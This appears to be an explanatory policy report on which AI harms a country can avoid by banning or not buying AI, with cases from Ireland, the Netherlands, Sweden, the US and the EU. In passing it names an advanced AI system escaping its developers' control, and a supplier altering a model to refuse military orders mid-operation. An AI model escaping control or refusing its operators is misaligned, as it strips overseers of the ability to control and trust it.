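# Which AI harms a country can opt out of and which it cannot

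## What it means for a country to opt out of an AI harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write text and software, recognise faces, steer cars and help banks and governments decide who gets a loan or a visa. Firms in a few countries, above all the United States and China, build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, but people almost everywhere use AI of some kind. An opt-out is a decision by a government that fears the effects of an AI system to ban it, block it, keep it out at the border or not buy it.

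How much an opt-out protects a country depends on the harm. If a country's police stop using face recognition, the wrongful arrests caused by its errors also stop. If the same country bans voice-cloning software, scammers abroad can still clone a grandson's voice and call his grandmother. The wrongful arrests are an avoidable harm, one that comes only from AI use inside the country and ends when that use ends. The fraud is a spillover, a harm caused by AI use elsewhere.

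### Excludable goods and avoidable harms

Economists have long drawn a similar line between goods. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it, as a cinema does with a ticket barrier. It is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines how far these terms help with advanced AI, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Its international examples cover all four combinations. An oil reserve is excludable and rivalrous, which makes it a private good. A satellite network is a club good, because it is excludable but can serve another user without leaving less for the rest. Ocean fish stocks are a common good, because they are open to everyone but fishing depletes them. A stable climate is a public good, because no country can be excluded from it and no country's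 benefit leaves less for others.

The owner of a good wants to exclude other people from it, whereas a country facing a harm wants to exclude itself. The harm is avoidable to the extent that the country can do so by its own decision. A spillover that strikes many countries at once is like a public good, except that it does harm instead of providing a benefit. For example, an engineered virus that infects one country is no less able to infect its neighbours.

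Whether a harm can be avoided also depends on who is trying to avoid it. A job applicant cannot escape an employer's screening software by declining to use AI herself, but her government can ban the software. Blomquist and colleagues similarly point out that a good can be public for a city, a country, a region or the whole world.

### Five routes into a country

AI harms reach a country most directly when someone there, such as a welfare office, a bank or a teenager, uses a system and people in the same country are affected. Hosting a data centre also belongs in this category, because it draws on the local grid whoever its customers are.

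AI can enter a country inside imported products such as cars and medical scanners. A government can in principle stop these at the border, though software is harder for customs officers to inspect than physical goods such as fruit. Sometimes a country objects to how a product was made, even though the product itself is harmless. It can then ban the product, but the ban does not help the people abroad who were harmed by its production.

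Foreigners can use AI to harm people in a country even if no one there buys or uses an AI product. Fraud, hacking and faked pictures arrive over ordinary telephone and internet lines, and the victim's government can only prosecute, filter and strengthen its defences. Foreign competition does harm in a less obvious way, when a firm abroad adopts AI, cuts its prices and takes customers from a domestic firm that has never used it. A domestic ban on AI may make this worse, because it prevents the domestic firm from using the same tool as its rival.

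Finally, some events would affect everyone, such as a pandemic that somebody started with an AI system's help, or an advanced system escaping its developers' control. A country that had never licensed an AI product would be as exposed to these as its neighbours.

### A test with four quantities

Simple arithmetic shows what an opt-out can achieve. Let D be the harm a country suffers from use at home, S the spillover, and B the benefit the country gets from use, all in the same unit. Let v be the share of use that continues despite a ban. This evasion can happen, for example, through a reseller or a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises the user's location.

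Without a ban, the country suffers harm of D + S and gets a benefit of B. With a ban, it suffers S + vD and keeps vB, because people who evade the ban still get the benefit and cause the harm. The ban therefore lets the country avoid (1 − v)D of harm, but the country loses (1 − v)B of benefit. The figures in the table are invented. Total harm is 100 in both cases, which differ only in how the harm reaches the country.

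| | Harm mostly from use at home | Harm mostly from spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from use at home (D) | 80 | 5 |
| Spillover (S) | 20 | 95 |
| Benefit of use (B) | 50 | 50 |
| Share of use that evades the ban (v) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harm the ban avoids | 60 | 3.75 |
| Benefit the ban costs | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Harm that remains | 40 | 96.25 |

Subtracting the cost from the harm avoided gives (1 − v)(D − B), a net gain of 22.5 in the left-hand column and a net loss of 33.75 in the right-hand one. S does not appear in the result, so the size of a spillover is no argument for a ban at home. Evasion shrinks the gain or the loss without turning one into the other, so a partly evaded ban on something harmful is still worth having if enforcing it costs less than the gain. If enforcing the ban in the left-hand column cost 25, the country would do better without it.

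The test makes three strong assumptions. First, it assumes that evaders account for the same share of the harm as of the benefit, but the people most determined to evade a ban may well be the ones who do the damage. If the evading quarter cause 60% of the harm in the left-hand column, the ban avoids only 32 of harm and still gives up 37.5 of benefit, so it is no longer worthwhile. Second, the test puts harm and benefit on one scale, which a government may refuse to do. It might hold that no saving in police time can make up for a wrongful arrest, and consider only the harm avoided. Third, the test treats S as fixed, but in practice a ban can push an activity across the border, or a large market's rules can lead foreign firms to change what they sell everywhere.

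### Data centres in Ireland

A single activity can cause both a harm that a country can opt out of and one that it cannot. Irish data centres, which run AI and other online services, are a well-documented example. They strain the local grid, and the power stations that supply them emit carbon dioxide, which warms every country.

On 23 November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), directed the grid operators to judge applications from new data centres on new criteria. According to a government answer published by the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament, they had to consider whether the site was in a constrained part of the grid, whether it could bring generation or storage at least equal to its own demand, and whether it could cut its consumption on request, with or without switching to that generation. The government denied in the answer that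 this was a moratorium, but in Dublin it came close to one. Just before Christmas EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, began telling data centre operators that new sites around the city would get no connection until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. The concern was about the grid, which EirGrid had warned might face rolling blackouts, and had little to do with the environment.

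The limits kept new sites off the Dublin grid, but data centres' electricity use kept growing. It rose from 4,012 gigawatt-hours in 2021 to 7,663 in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015, 14% in 2021 and 23% in 2025. They accounted for about four-fifths of the increase under the limits between 2021 and 2025, while all other customers together added only 831 gigawatt-hours. Sites that already held contracts could keep adding servers, and the CRU cites a forecast in which contracted demand alone raises the share to 31% by 2034. In the test, exempt sites have the same effect as v, although they broke no rule.

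Even so, the restrictions probably kept a good deal of demand off the grid. The CRU's discussions with the industry suggested that looser rules could add another 5.8 gigawatts of demand over about 15 years. *Potential impact of the Large Energy User Connection Policy* (Bonserio and Daly, 2026) points out that this nearly equals Ireland's record demand of 6.02 gigawatts.

The curbs did far less for the climate, if they helped it at all, because developers could build elsewhere. Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry group, blamed the curbs for driving projects abroad. The Irish Times (2024) reported a tally by the group's adviser of more than €7 billion in new Microsoft projects in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, and about €1.2 billion from Google in Belgium and Norway. The group wanted the curbs lifted, and some of that money would have gone to those countries anyway. The effect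 on emissions also depends on where a project is built, because a data centre on Norwegian hydropower emits less than one on the Irish grid, which got 42% of its power from natural gas in 2024. Other operators stayed in Ireland, and The Journal (2024) found some of them burning fossil fuels themselves to get round the limits on grid connections.

Ireland's small share of global data centre use also makes a climate effect unlikely. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which Ireland's share is about 1.6%. The IEA projects that emissions from data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. If Ireland had closed all its data centres and none of the work had moved elsewhere, growth in the rest of the world would have cancelled out the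 saving within months.

Ireland lost investment by limiting new power connections for data centers. Duggan (2025) reported in *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers* that new projects had largely stopped by the time the regulator lifted the moratorium in December 2025. The country opted out of hosting but kept using AI, since a chatbot works just as well from a server in Frankfurt. This was a smaller sacrifice than a ban on use would be, but it works only while some other country is willing to host.

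Under the rules of December 2025, a new data centre must have generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its maximum demand. Within six years it must also cover at least 80% of its yearly consumption from additional Irish renewable projects. Bonserio and Daly calculate that if all 5.8 gigawatts were built, gas use in Irish power stations would be double the official projection in 2030 and five times the projection in 2040, because the sites may run on fossil fuel during the first six years. This is close to a worst case, since operators may build much less. The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) reports that the big firms are still turning elsewhere because of a lack of power. The government wants them to stay. In June 2026 it refused to back an opposition motion for a levy on data centres, and the energy minister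 compared the industry to German carmaking, as Matthews (2026) reported in *Energy minister says data centres are good for Ireland*.

### How countries' efforts combine

Once a harm spills over borders, each country's safety depends heavily on what the others do and how their efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways efforts can combine. Under summation, every contribution counts towards a shared total. Under best shot, only the largest effort counts, and under weakest link, only the smallest. Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a low, round island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a sea wall along its coast. The flood comes in over the lowest wall, so whatever the neighbours spent on building higher than that is wasted.

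Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 6 and 1 (invented figures again). Total protection is 16 if their efforts add up (summation), 9 if only the largest effort counts (best shot), and 1 if only the smallest counts (weakest link). If the two richer countries help the third raise its effort to 3, protection rises to 18 under summation, stays at 9 under best shot, and triples to 3 under weakest link. Paying for another country's precautions therefore makes the most sense for weakest-link problems.

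Scott Barrett applied the scheme to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and AI Impacts, a project on the long-term effects of AI, reprinted his table in 2016. Cutting carbon emissions depends on aggregate effort, defending against asteroids depends on the single best effort, and eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link. Barrett adds mutual restraint, where countries stay safe by not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons, and coordination, where they only need to pick the same standard. Agreements on a common standard more or less enforce themselves once enough countries join, but agreements on restraint or aggregate effort do not, because each country gains by leaving the burden to others.

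AI safety includes several of these types of problem. Blomquist and colleagues treat shared standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, because developers could otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest. A breakthrough in proving mathematically that software behaves as intended would be a best shot. Basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI is a weakest-link task, like disease surveillance. This classification may be too neat, because a best-shot problem can become a weakest-link one. A single laboratory can discover a safety technique, but if one careless developer can endanger everyone, the technique protects people only once every developer has adopted it.

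An opt-out does little in any of these situations. When safety depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, an opt-out adds only one country's share, and when it depends on the best single effort, an opt-out adds nothing. When safety depends on the weakest effort, an opt-out helps only if the country opting out was the weak one, which is unlikely for most countries because they develop no frontier models. Blomquist and colleagues admit that the language of global public goods can also mislead here. If responsibility for safety belongs to everybody, the few states and firms that create most of the risk may find it easier to neglect their share of it. Poorer countries may also suspect that common safety rules will slow their access to the technology.

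### National rules, trade measures and agreements

A government can choose from three kinds of national rule, which apply inside its border: a ban, a limit on what public bodies buy, or a market-access condition, which a foreign provider must meet to sell in the country. Providers sometimes respond to such conditions with a geoblock, refusing to serve users in that country, which creates an opt-out the government never ordered.

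Trade measures apply at the border. An import ban is usually based on a product's characteristics. Governments can also restrict imports based on how a product was made, but these process-based rules are harder to defend under trade law. Export controls limit what a country's own firms may supply to foreigners, so countries that wanted the product go without it. None of these measures can recall copies of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) once they are in circulation.

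Of the three, only international agreements are designed to change what other governments do at home. They are also the slowest, and a country with no frontier developers has little to bargain with except its vote and access to its market.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 and phasing in over several years, is the most extensive national-style rule so far. It bans some practices, including social scoring and certain manipulative systems. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sift job applications or assess creditworthiness, must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 2, the Act binds any provider that puts a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market,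 wherever the provider is based. It also binds providers and users of AI systems outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it, so an Indian contractor that ranks applicants for a French employer must comply. The Act does not cover military or national-security uses, or an American laboratory whose models and their output never reach Europe, however dangerous its experiments. It is therefore a large-scale condition of market access, and it mainly affects D. It lowers S only where a firm finds it cheaper to build one compliant version for the whole world.

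*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) compares nine areas of policy against four reasons for acting internationally. The first is cross-border externalities, which this report calls spillovers. The second is regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move to escape strict rules. The third is uneven governance capacity, which means that some states lack the staff or expertise to regulate. The fourth is interoperability, the need for different countries' rules and technical standards to fit together.

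Of externalities, uneven capacity and interoperability, only externalities are themselves spillovers. Uneven capacity matters even when a harm comes entirely from use at home, because a state that cannot enforce its own ban has a high v. Interoperability concerns the cost of having rules. Twenty countries might each be able to deal with a harm alone and still prefer a single form for companies to fill in.

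Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international action in five of the nine areas:

- oversight of the companies that rent out computing power
- content provenance, meaning ways to trace where a picture or text came from
- evaluations of models
- monitoring of incidents
- protocols for managing risk

The benefits of internationalising governance are lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), the distribution of chips, and the reduction of bias. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the institutes behind the study, would leave these four to national governments or to lighter forms of cooperation. Bias and privacy fit the distinction between avoidable harms and spillovers well, since a government can do a lot about biased software in its own hospitals without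 other countries' agreement. Chips fit it badly because who gets the hardware for frontier models affects everybody. A low or mixed score for chips may reflect how few countries control the supply, or how reluctant those countries are to share the decision.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the same four reasons for coordination but also lists its drawbacks. Countries give up some sovereignty. They experiment less with different rules, so everyone learns more slowly which ones work. Negotiations between governments with different values can take a long time, and a common framework leaves each country less room to adapt the rules to its own economy and institutions.

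Those burdens are much the same whatever the harm, but the gain depends on S. In the right-hand column of the table, an agreement that cut the spillover by only a tenth would reduce harm by 9.5, about two and a half times as much as the ban would, and the country could keep using AI. In the left-hand column, the same agreement would reduce harm by 2, compared with 60 for the ban, and few governments would spend years negotiating for that.

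## Government bans on its own use of AI

AI harms are easiest for a country to avoid when they come from its own government's use of AI. The government can cancel a contract or switch off the software without having to block websites or inspect shipments, and if officials obey, there is little or no evasion. But it first has to notice the harm and want to end it, which took years in the Netherlands.

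### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch state pays parents a monthly benefit towards the cost of childcare. Between about 2005 and 2019 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and told them to pay back their whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros.

From April 2013 the authority's benefits office also used a risk model, which the Dutch finance ministry described in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Each month, before any money went out, the model gave every childcare or rent claim awaiting a decision a score from 0 to 1. A high score meant the claim resembled earlier ones in which staff had found mistakes. The average was 0.05, and over 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims by hand as they had time for, without knowing the scores or why the model had picked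 those claims.

The office had trained the model on thousands of past claims. Income, the number of children, single parenthood and the distance between home and childcare all affected the score. Applicants without Dutch citizenship also got a higher score. The ministry said nationality was included because of a fraud involving Bulgarians at the time and because, in the experience of staff, non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes. According to a later letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's gazette, nationality also entered the model through the age of an applicant's citizen number, since anyone who has recently moved to the country has a new one.

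A high score could harm parents even when their claim was correct. The check delayed a new applicant's first payment by a month, or sometimes several. Parents who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount, but had to wait for any increase they had requested. If a parent failed to send a document, or the office lost it, the office could wrongly cut the benefit. The office had meant early checks to spare parents large repayments later, but the law was so harsh, and officials applied it so strictly, that a parent could lose the whole benefit over a small error. The thousand highest childcare scores included a disproportionate number of single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes under €20,000. The ministry attributed this partly to poorer families receiving the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare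 benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says discrimination was central to the system's design from the start. The Dutch data-protection authority also found the use of nationality discriminatory, and Computable reported a fine of €2.75 million over the tax authority's handling of nationality data.

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised as victims 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who had applied, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). It had awarded them nearly €1.8 billion, an average of about €40,400 each, not counting any claims for additional damage. These figures cover the whole scandal, and the model's share of it is uncertain. The wrongful accusations began about eight years before the model was introduced, and the strict repayment rules would have ruined families regardless of how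 the office chose whom to check. The total may also be somewhat too high. In a July 2026 letter from the Ministerie van Financiën (2026), the state secretary responsible accepted that press reports of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions in parliament.

The office stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. Managers shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's privacy law, not a law against AI. The office had never properly described the model's privacy risks in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires.

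The office could easily switch the model off, but it had run it for six and a half years before doing so. The test in the previous section compares the harm to a country with the benefit to that country, and here the harm and the benefit went to different people. The office gained a quick way to sort claims, while the harm fell on applicants with little money and little influence over the office. A government can therefore keep using a system that fails the test for the country as a whole. The office also did not give up on selection software, and in 2021 it was developing a new model to help decide whether an applicant needed personal help, a letter or a correction. An office that cannot check every claim has to choose which ones to check, and officials who choose by hand can be biased too.

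### The European ban on social scoring

A legislature can also ban a use of AI before any office adopts it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. For example, a city may not use such a rating to refuse someone a flat because of parking fines. The ban applies to both public bodies and private firms.

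The ban is EU law, so a national government cannot drop it when money is short or a fraud scandal is in the news. The Dutch office added its nationality indicator under that kind of pressure. Enforcement against the state is less certain, because the Act lets each member country decide how far its public bodies can be fined.

The ban might not have stopped the Dutch model, which made decisions about benefits using data mostly from benefit claims rather than from an unrelated setting. A lawyer could argue that extra checks based on nationality were unjustified treatment, but would also have to show that the model rated people, although the office had built it to find errors in claims. The Act's "high-risk" category fits the model better because it expressly includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Few European governments had admitted to wanting the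 practice that the EU banned, and they can keep using the benefit systems they already had if those systems meet the Act's requirements.

### Sweden's block on ChatGPT and Claude

Most governments' opt-outs are more limited than this and come from an IT department. On 26 October 2026 Sweden's Government Offices, which include the prime minister's staff and the ministries, blocked two American chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, on work computers. Mikael Wettercrantz, the digital director, told staff that using AI services without an agreement could affect information security, according to *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (Dagens PS, 2026). The tax agency and the board that runs Sweden's institutions for compulsory care had introduced similar blocks.

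Sweden's Government Offices kept Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Staff who try to open ChatGPT or Claude are redirected to it, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The government had approved Copilot after a risk assessment and extra security measures. Microsoft also has an agreement with the Swedish government, which the makers of the blocked services lacked. *Небезпечний ШІ* (2026), in the Ukrainian weekly Закон і Бізнес, explains that without a data-protection agreement, a provider may store what officials type and use it to train later models.

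Sweden opted out of a way of handling data but kept the technology. Microsoft built Copilot on models from OpenAI, so an official who tries to open ChatGPT and ends up in Copilot may well get an answer from another OpenAI model. In September 2025 Microsoft also began to offer Claude in parts of the business version of Copilot, although it later left Claude switched off by default for customers in the EU. Dolejš reports in *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích* that some staff can still use ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform called Intric.

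A government gives up much less by opting out of an AI system when it has a good substitute. In the left-hand column of the earlier table, the system did 80 of harm and 50 of good, a quarter of use evaded the ban, and the ban produced a net gain of 22.5. Suppose that those who obey the ban switch to an approved tool that would, at the same level of use, do 10 of harm and 40 of good. The ban then avoids three-quarters of 70 in harm, or 52.5, and gives up three-quarters of 10 in good, or 7.5. The net gain doubles to 45. These figures are also invented, but they help explain why a ministry would block one chatbot and offer another on the same screen.

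An agreement about data does not reduce a chatbot's other harms. If Copilot invents a legal precedent and an official puts it in a briefing, Sweden is no better off than it was with ChatGPT. Microsoft is also subject to American law, which lets the authorities demand data that American firms hold abroad, a risk Sweden evidently accepted.

Staff can get around the block by using their own phones. It is hard to know how many do, because a block on work computers doesn't record what happens on private devices. Careless use in the office is better documented. According to Dolejš, an internal check at Sweden's transport administration found staff putting sensitive information into ten different AI tools. If a block moves that habit to private phones, the information still reaches a provider that has no agreement with the employer, and the employer can no longer notice. Even a little evasion could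 then cause much of the harm the block was meant to prevent. This is another argument for offering staff an approved tool, since people with a decent chatbot at work have less reason to use a private one.

### DeepSeek on government devices

Governments have been stricter with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices within weeks, and the Czech Republic followed that July. Sweden's Government Offices had also restricted it before they turned to ChatGPT and Claude. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published a late-July order requiring federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The department's main concerns were that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that the Chinese authorities could get access to them and to sensitive American data (Chan,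 2026, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*).

A better contract would not solve this problem. If OpenAI promises not to train on a customer's documents, a court can enforce the promise. DeepSeek could make the same promise, but a foreign customer has little reason to think the company would keep it if the Chinese state demanded otherwise.

DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, and an agency that runs a downloaded copy on its own server need not send anything to China. The Czech cyber-security agency exempted open models from its 2025 warning if they run locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers. The American order goes further by covering other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. Such a rule might protect an agency from flaws or slanted answers built into the model, which a local copy would still contain. But it is much harder to apply,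 because an official can see whether a DeepSeek app is on a phone but may not know which model a supplier used to build a translation tool. An agency could therefore break the rule without knowing it.

The order may have changed little in practice. It covers 102 agencies, but there was no public sign that any of them had been using DeepSeek, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). If none was, the ban had no immediate harms or benefits to remove, and its value lies in stopping agencies from starting. Everyone else in the United States could still use the models, and blocking the public's access would be more difficult.

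### Security or protectionism

China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said national security was a pretext, according to the state newspaper Global Times in *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). China has an obvious interest in saying so, but American critics make a similar complaint about America's allies. In *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, Omaar attacks British plans to favour computing infrastructure on British soil for important government projects, even when a foreign service is just as secure. Omaar argues that a server's location does not make it safe and that keeping data at home can add risk. On this view, a rule that shuts out foreign firms but does little for security is protectionist, whatever its stated purpose.

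The best reply is to ask whether a rule targets a risk or a country. Sweden's block does well by this test. It shut out two American services but sent their users to a third, and a foreign company can remove the stated obstacle, a missing agreement. The DeepSeek bans do single out a company because of its country, but the danger they address depends on which government can give that company orders. Omaar's point about the location of servers does not answer that concern. The point is stronger against the part of the American order that covers products running entirely on American machines. The worry about Chinese servers does not apply to those products, so some other danger has to justify banning them.

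Trade law often allows a government to favour domestic AI when it buys for its own use. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services exempts such purchases from its main rules against discrimination. Members that have signed a separate agreement must open some public contracts to each other's bidders, with an exception for national security. When a government favours domestic AI, its own taxpayers bear much of the burden, through higher prices or worse software.

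### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep the company out of defence contracts. Protectionism cannot explain the decision, because Anthropic is American. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

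On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

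Sweden worried about what a supplier might learn from its officials, while the Pentagon worried that a supplier might interfere with its own product, for example by changing a model to refuse certain orders during an operation. The department can avoid that danger from Anthropic by not using Claude. But any company that hosts or updates its own model has similar power over it, so changing suppliers mostly changes whom the department has to trust. If the department ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer couldn't change it later. The model would still contain whatever the developer had trained into it, though, and it might be weaker than the alternatives.

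This opt-out is also unusual because it may affect more than the quality of the government's software. If a company can lose government business by asking for limits on how the military uses its model, other companies will be slower to ask. The government argues that elected leaders and the law, rather than a contractor, should decide how the armed forces fight. That is a serious argument for choosing a supplier with fewer conditions, but a weaker one for calling the company a security risk. The California ruling shows that even a government acting as a customer can face limits on its reasons for dropping a supplier.

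### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, one of the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out, show the limit of what a government can achieve by its own restraint. Once switched on, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. A state that refuses to own them avoids some harms. Its forces will not kill civilians because a machine misidentified a tractor as a tank, and its commanders cannot blame software for a war crime.

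A country that refuses to own autonomous weapons can still be attacked with them. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for and select targets on its own. No Ukrainian rule on buying weapons could have stopped Russia from using it. Refusing to own autonomous weapons might even increase the danger, if they turn out to be the best defence against an enemy's drones or if an enemy takes the refusal for weakness.

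Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. Russia was among the three against, and in late 2025 the United States also voted against a follow-up resolution. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one government can block a result. The talks' expert group had to draw up elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even if it fully succeeded, governments would still have to negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty.

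Members would also have to stay in a treaty when a neighbour remained outside it. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had given up anti-personnel mines under the Ottawa treaty of 1997, which Russia never joined. In 2025 all five decided to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

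## The American import ban on Chinese connected-car software

A government can end its own use of an AI system by cancelling a contract, but to keep the system out of private hands, it has to control what firms import and sell. This is easiest when the software comes inside something as large as a car. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department banned certain Chinese and Russian software and communication parts from new cars. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, published the rule and the reasons for it in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025).

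### What the rule bans

The rule covers connectivity systems and automated driving systems. A connectivity system is the hardware and software that lets a car exchange data by radio, for example over mobile networks, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. An automated driving system can do all the driving for a sustained period, even if only on certain roads. It may use a neural network, a kind of AI that learns from examples instead of following written instructions. The rule exempts software that only helps a human driver steer or brake. The bureau considered including driver assistance, operating systems and battery management, but left them out after the industry asked for a narrower rule.

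The ban applies when a company with a link to China or Russia designed, developed, made or supplied the software or part. A company has such a link if it is headquartered in either country, or if Chinese or Russian owners can decide important matters in it, wherever it operates. Owners can have that power without a majority of the shares, through a dominant minority stake or seats on the board. An American firm does not acquire a link just because a Chinese citizen works on its code.

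| What the rule bans | What triggers the ban | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Importing or selling new cars with covered software | A Chinese or Russian link in the software | Model year 2027 |
| Selling new connected cars, or running commercial services with self-driving ones | A Chinese or Russian link in the carmaker, whatever the origin of the parts | Model year 2027 |
| Importing communication hardware | A Chinese or Russian link in the hardware | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

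The services in the second row include robotaxis, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's summary, *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*.

Carmakers and importers must certify their own supply chains. They must send the bureau a Declaration of Conformity at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year if there is any foreign interest in the software or hardware. A carmaker lists its models in the declaration, certifies that the covered software has no Chinese or Russian link, and confirms that it has checked. The carmaker or a third party must hold documents that identify the author, supplier and date of every proprietary addition to the software. The bureau had wanted a full list of components with each declaration, but dropped the demand after firms objected.

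A firm that finds a misleading error about a part's origin has 60 days to correct its declaration, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security. If its products no longer qualify, it has 30 days to stop importing or selling them. When the rule came out, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 per violation. A firm can also ask for permission to do something the rule prohibits, and the bureau decides case by case.

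### Harms that arrive with the car

The bureau's main concerns are spying and sabotage. Cars record their drivers' locations and voices, and a compromised system could copy data from the drivers' phones. Data from many cars could reveal how energy and transport sites operate, or how quickly the police respond to an emergency. Someone with control of the software could stop engines or apply brakes, perhaps in many cars at once to block major roads. Chinese and Russian law lets the authorities compel companies to help them. Companies in China must also report software flaws to the authorities before fixing them.

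A country can largely avoid these harms by keeping the cars out, even if the person giving the orders is in another country, because the cameras, the modem and the brakes are all inside the car. A car in Shanghai cannot film a military base in Texas or block a tunnel in New York.

The ban removes the access that a Chinese or Russian supplier has from the start, but foreign hackers can still break into cars that contain nothing from either country. The bureau cites the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in a software update that affected more than 18,000 users. SolarWinds is an American company, so a rule about the origin of software would not have stopped the attack. In the earlier test, the risk of such break-ins is part of the spillover S.

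The size of the avoidable harm is hard to estimate. One commenter on the draft called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason to avoid a conflict. The bureau admitted that many of the risks lie in the future, but replied that a government might decide an attack was worth it. Some data transfers don't require hacking. One large Chinese carmaker says in its American privacy policy that it may send personal data to its headquarters in China.

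### Why cars are easier to control than websites

A car has a serial number and, unlike software, cannot be downloaded. Customs officers can hold it at a port, and its owner must register it before driving it on public roads. The bureau expected the rule to affect only 27 to 215 firms and to bring in about 430 declarations, applications and requests for advice a year. At 20 hours each, that is work for four or five people, and the bureau estimated the government's total cost at $1.3 million a year. A government that blocks a chatbot, by contrast, may have to deal with millions of users, any of whom can try a VPN.

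However, customs officers cannot see who wrote a car's software. The rule therefore relies on pressuring carmakers, which could lose factories, dealers and a large market if they lie. It also applies to cars built in American factories, since a check at the port would miss Chinese software installed in Michigan.

Cars also download software updates after they are sold. An update requires the carmaker to revise its declaration only if the declaration could now mislead the bureau about where the software came from. Because updates arrive online, the government cannot inspect them at the border and depends on the carmaker to keep out software from banned suppliers.

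A ban based on who supplied the software is crude because it excludes harmless Chinese code and allows badly written code from elsewhere. In this respect it resembles a process-based import rule, although its purpose is to protect people at home. Regulators could instead test what the software does, but the bureau points out that no single line of code determines how a modern automated driving system reacts. An inspector could easily miss a hidden weakness in such a system, and finding out who owns the supplier is usually easier.

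### What still gets through

Dealers may still sell cars from before model year 2027, whatever software they contain, and owners may still drive them. The rule also cannot retrieve data that cars have already sent abroad.

The rule applies to firms and people in the United States who make cars or import them for sale. It therefore does not appear to stop a visitor from driving a Chinese car across the border from Mexico, where the Chinese carmaker BYD launched a cheap electric model in 2024. A single visiting car could film a military base, though it would take many more to block a city's roads.

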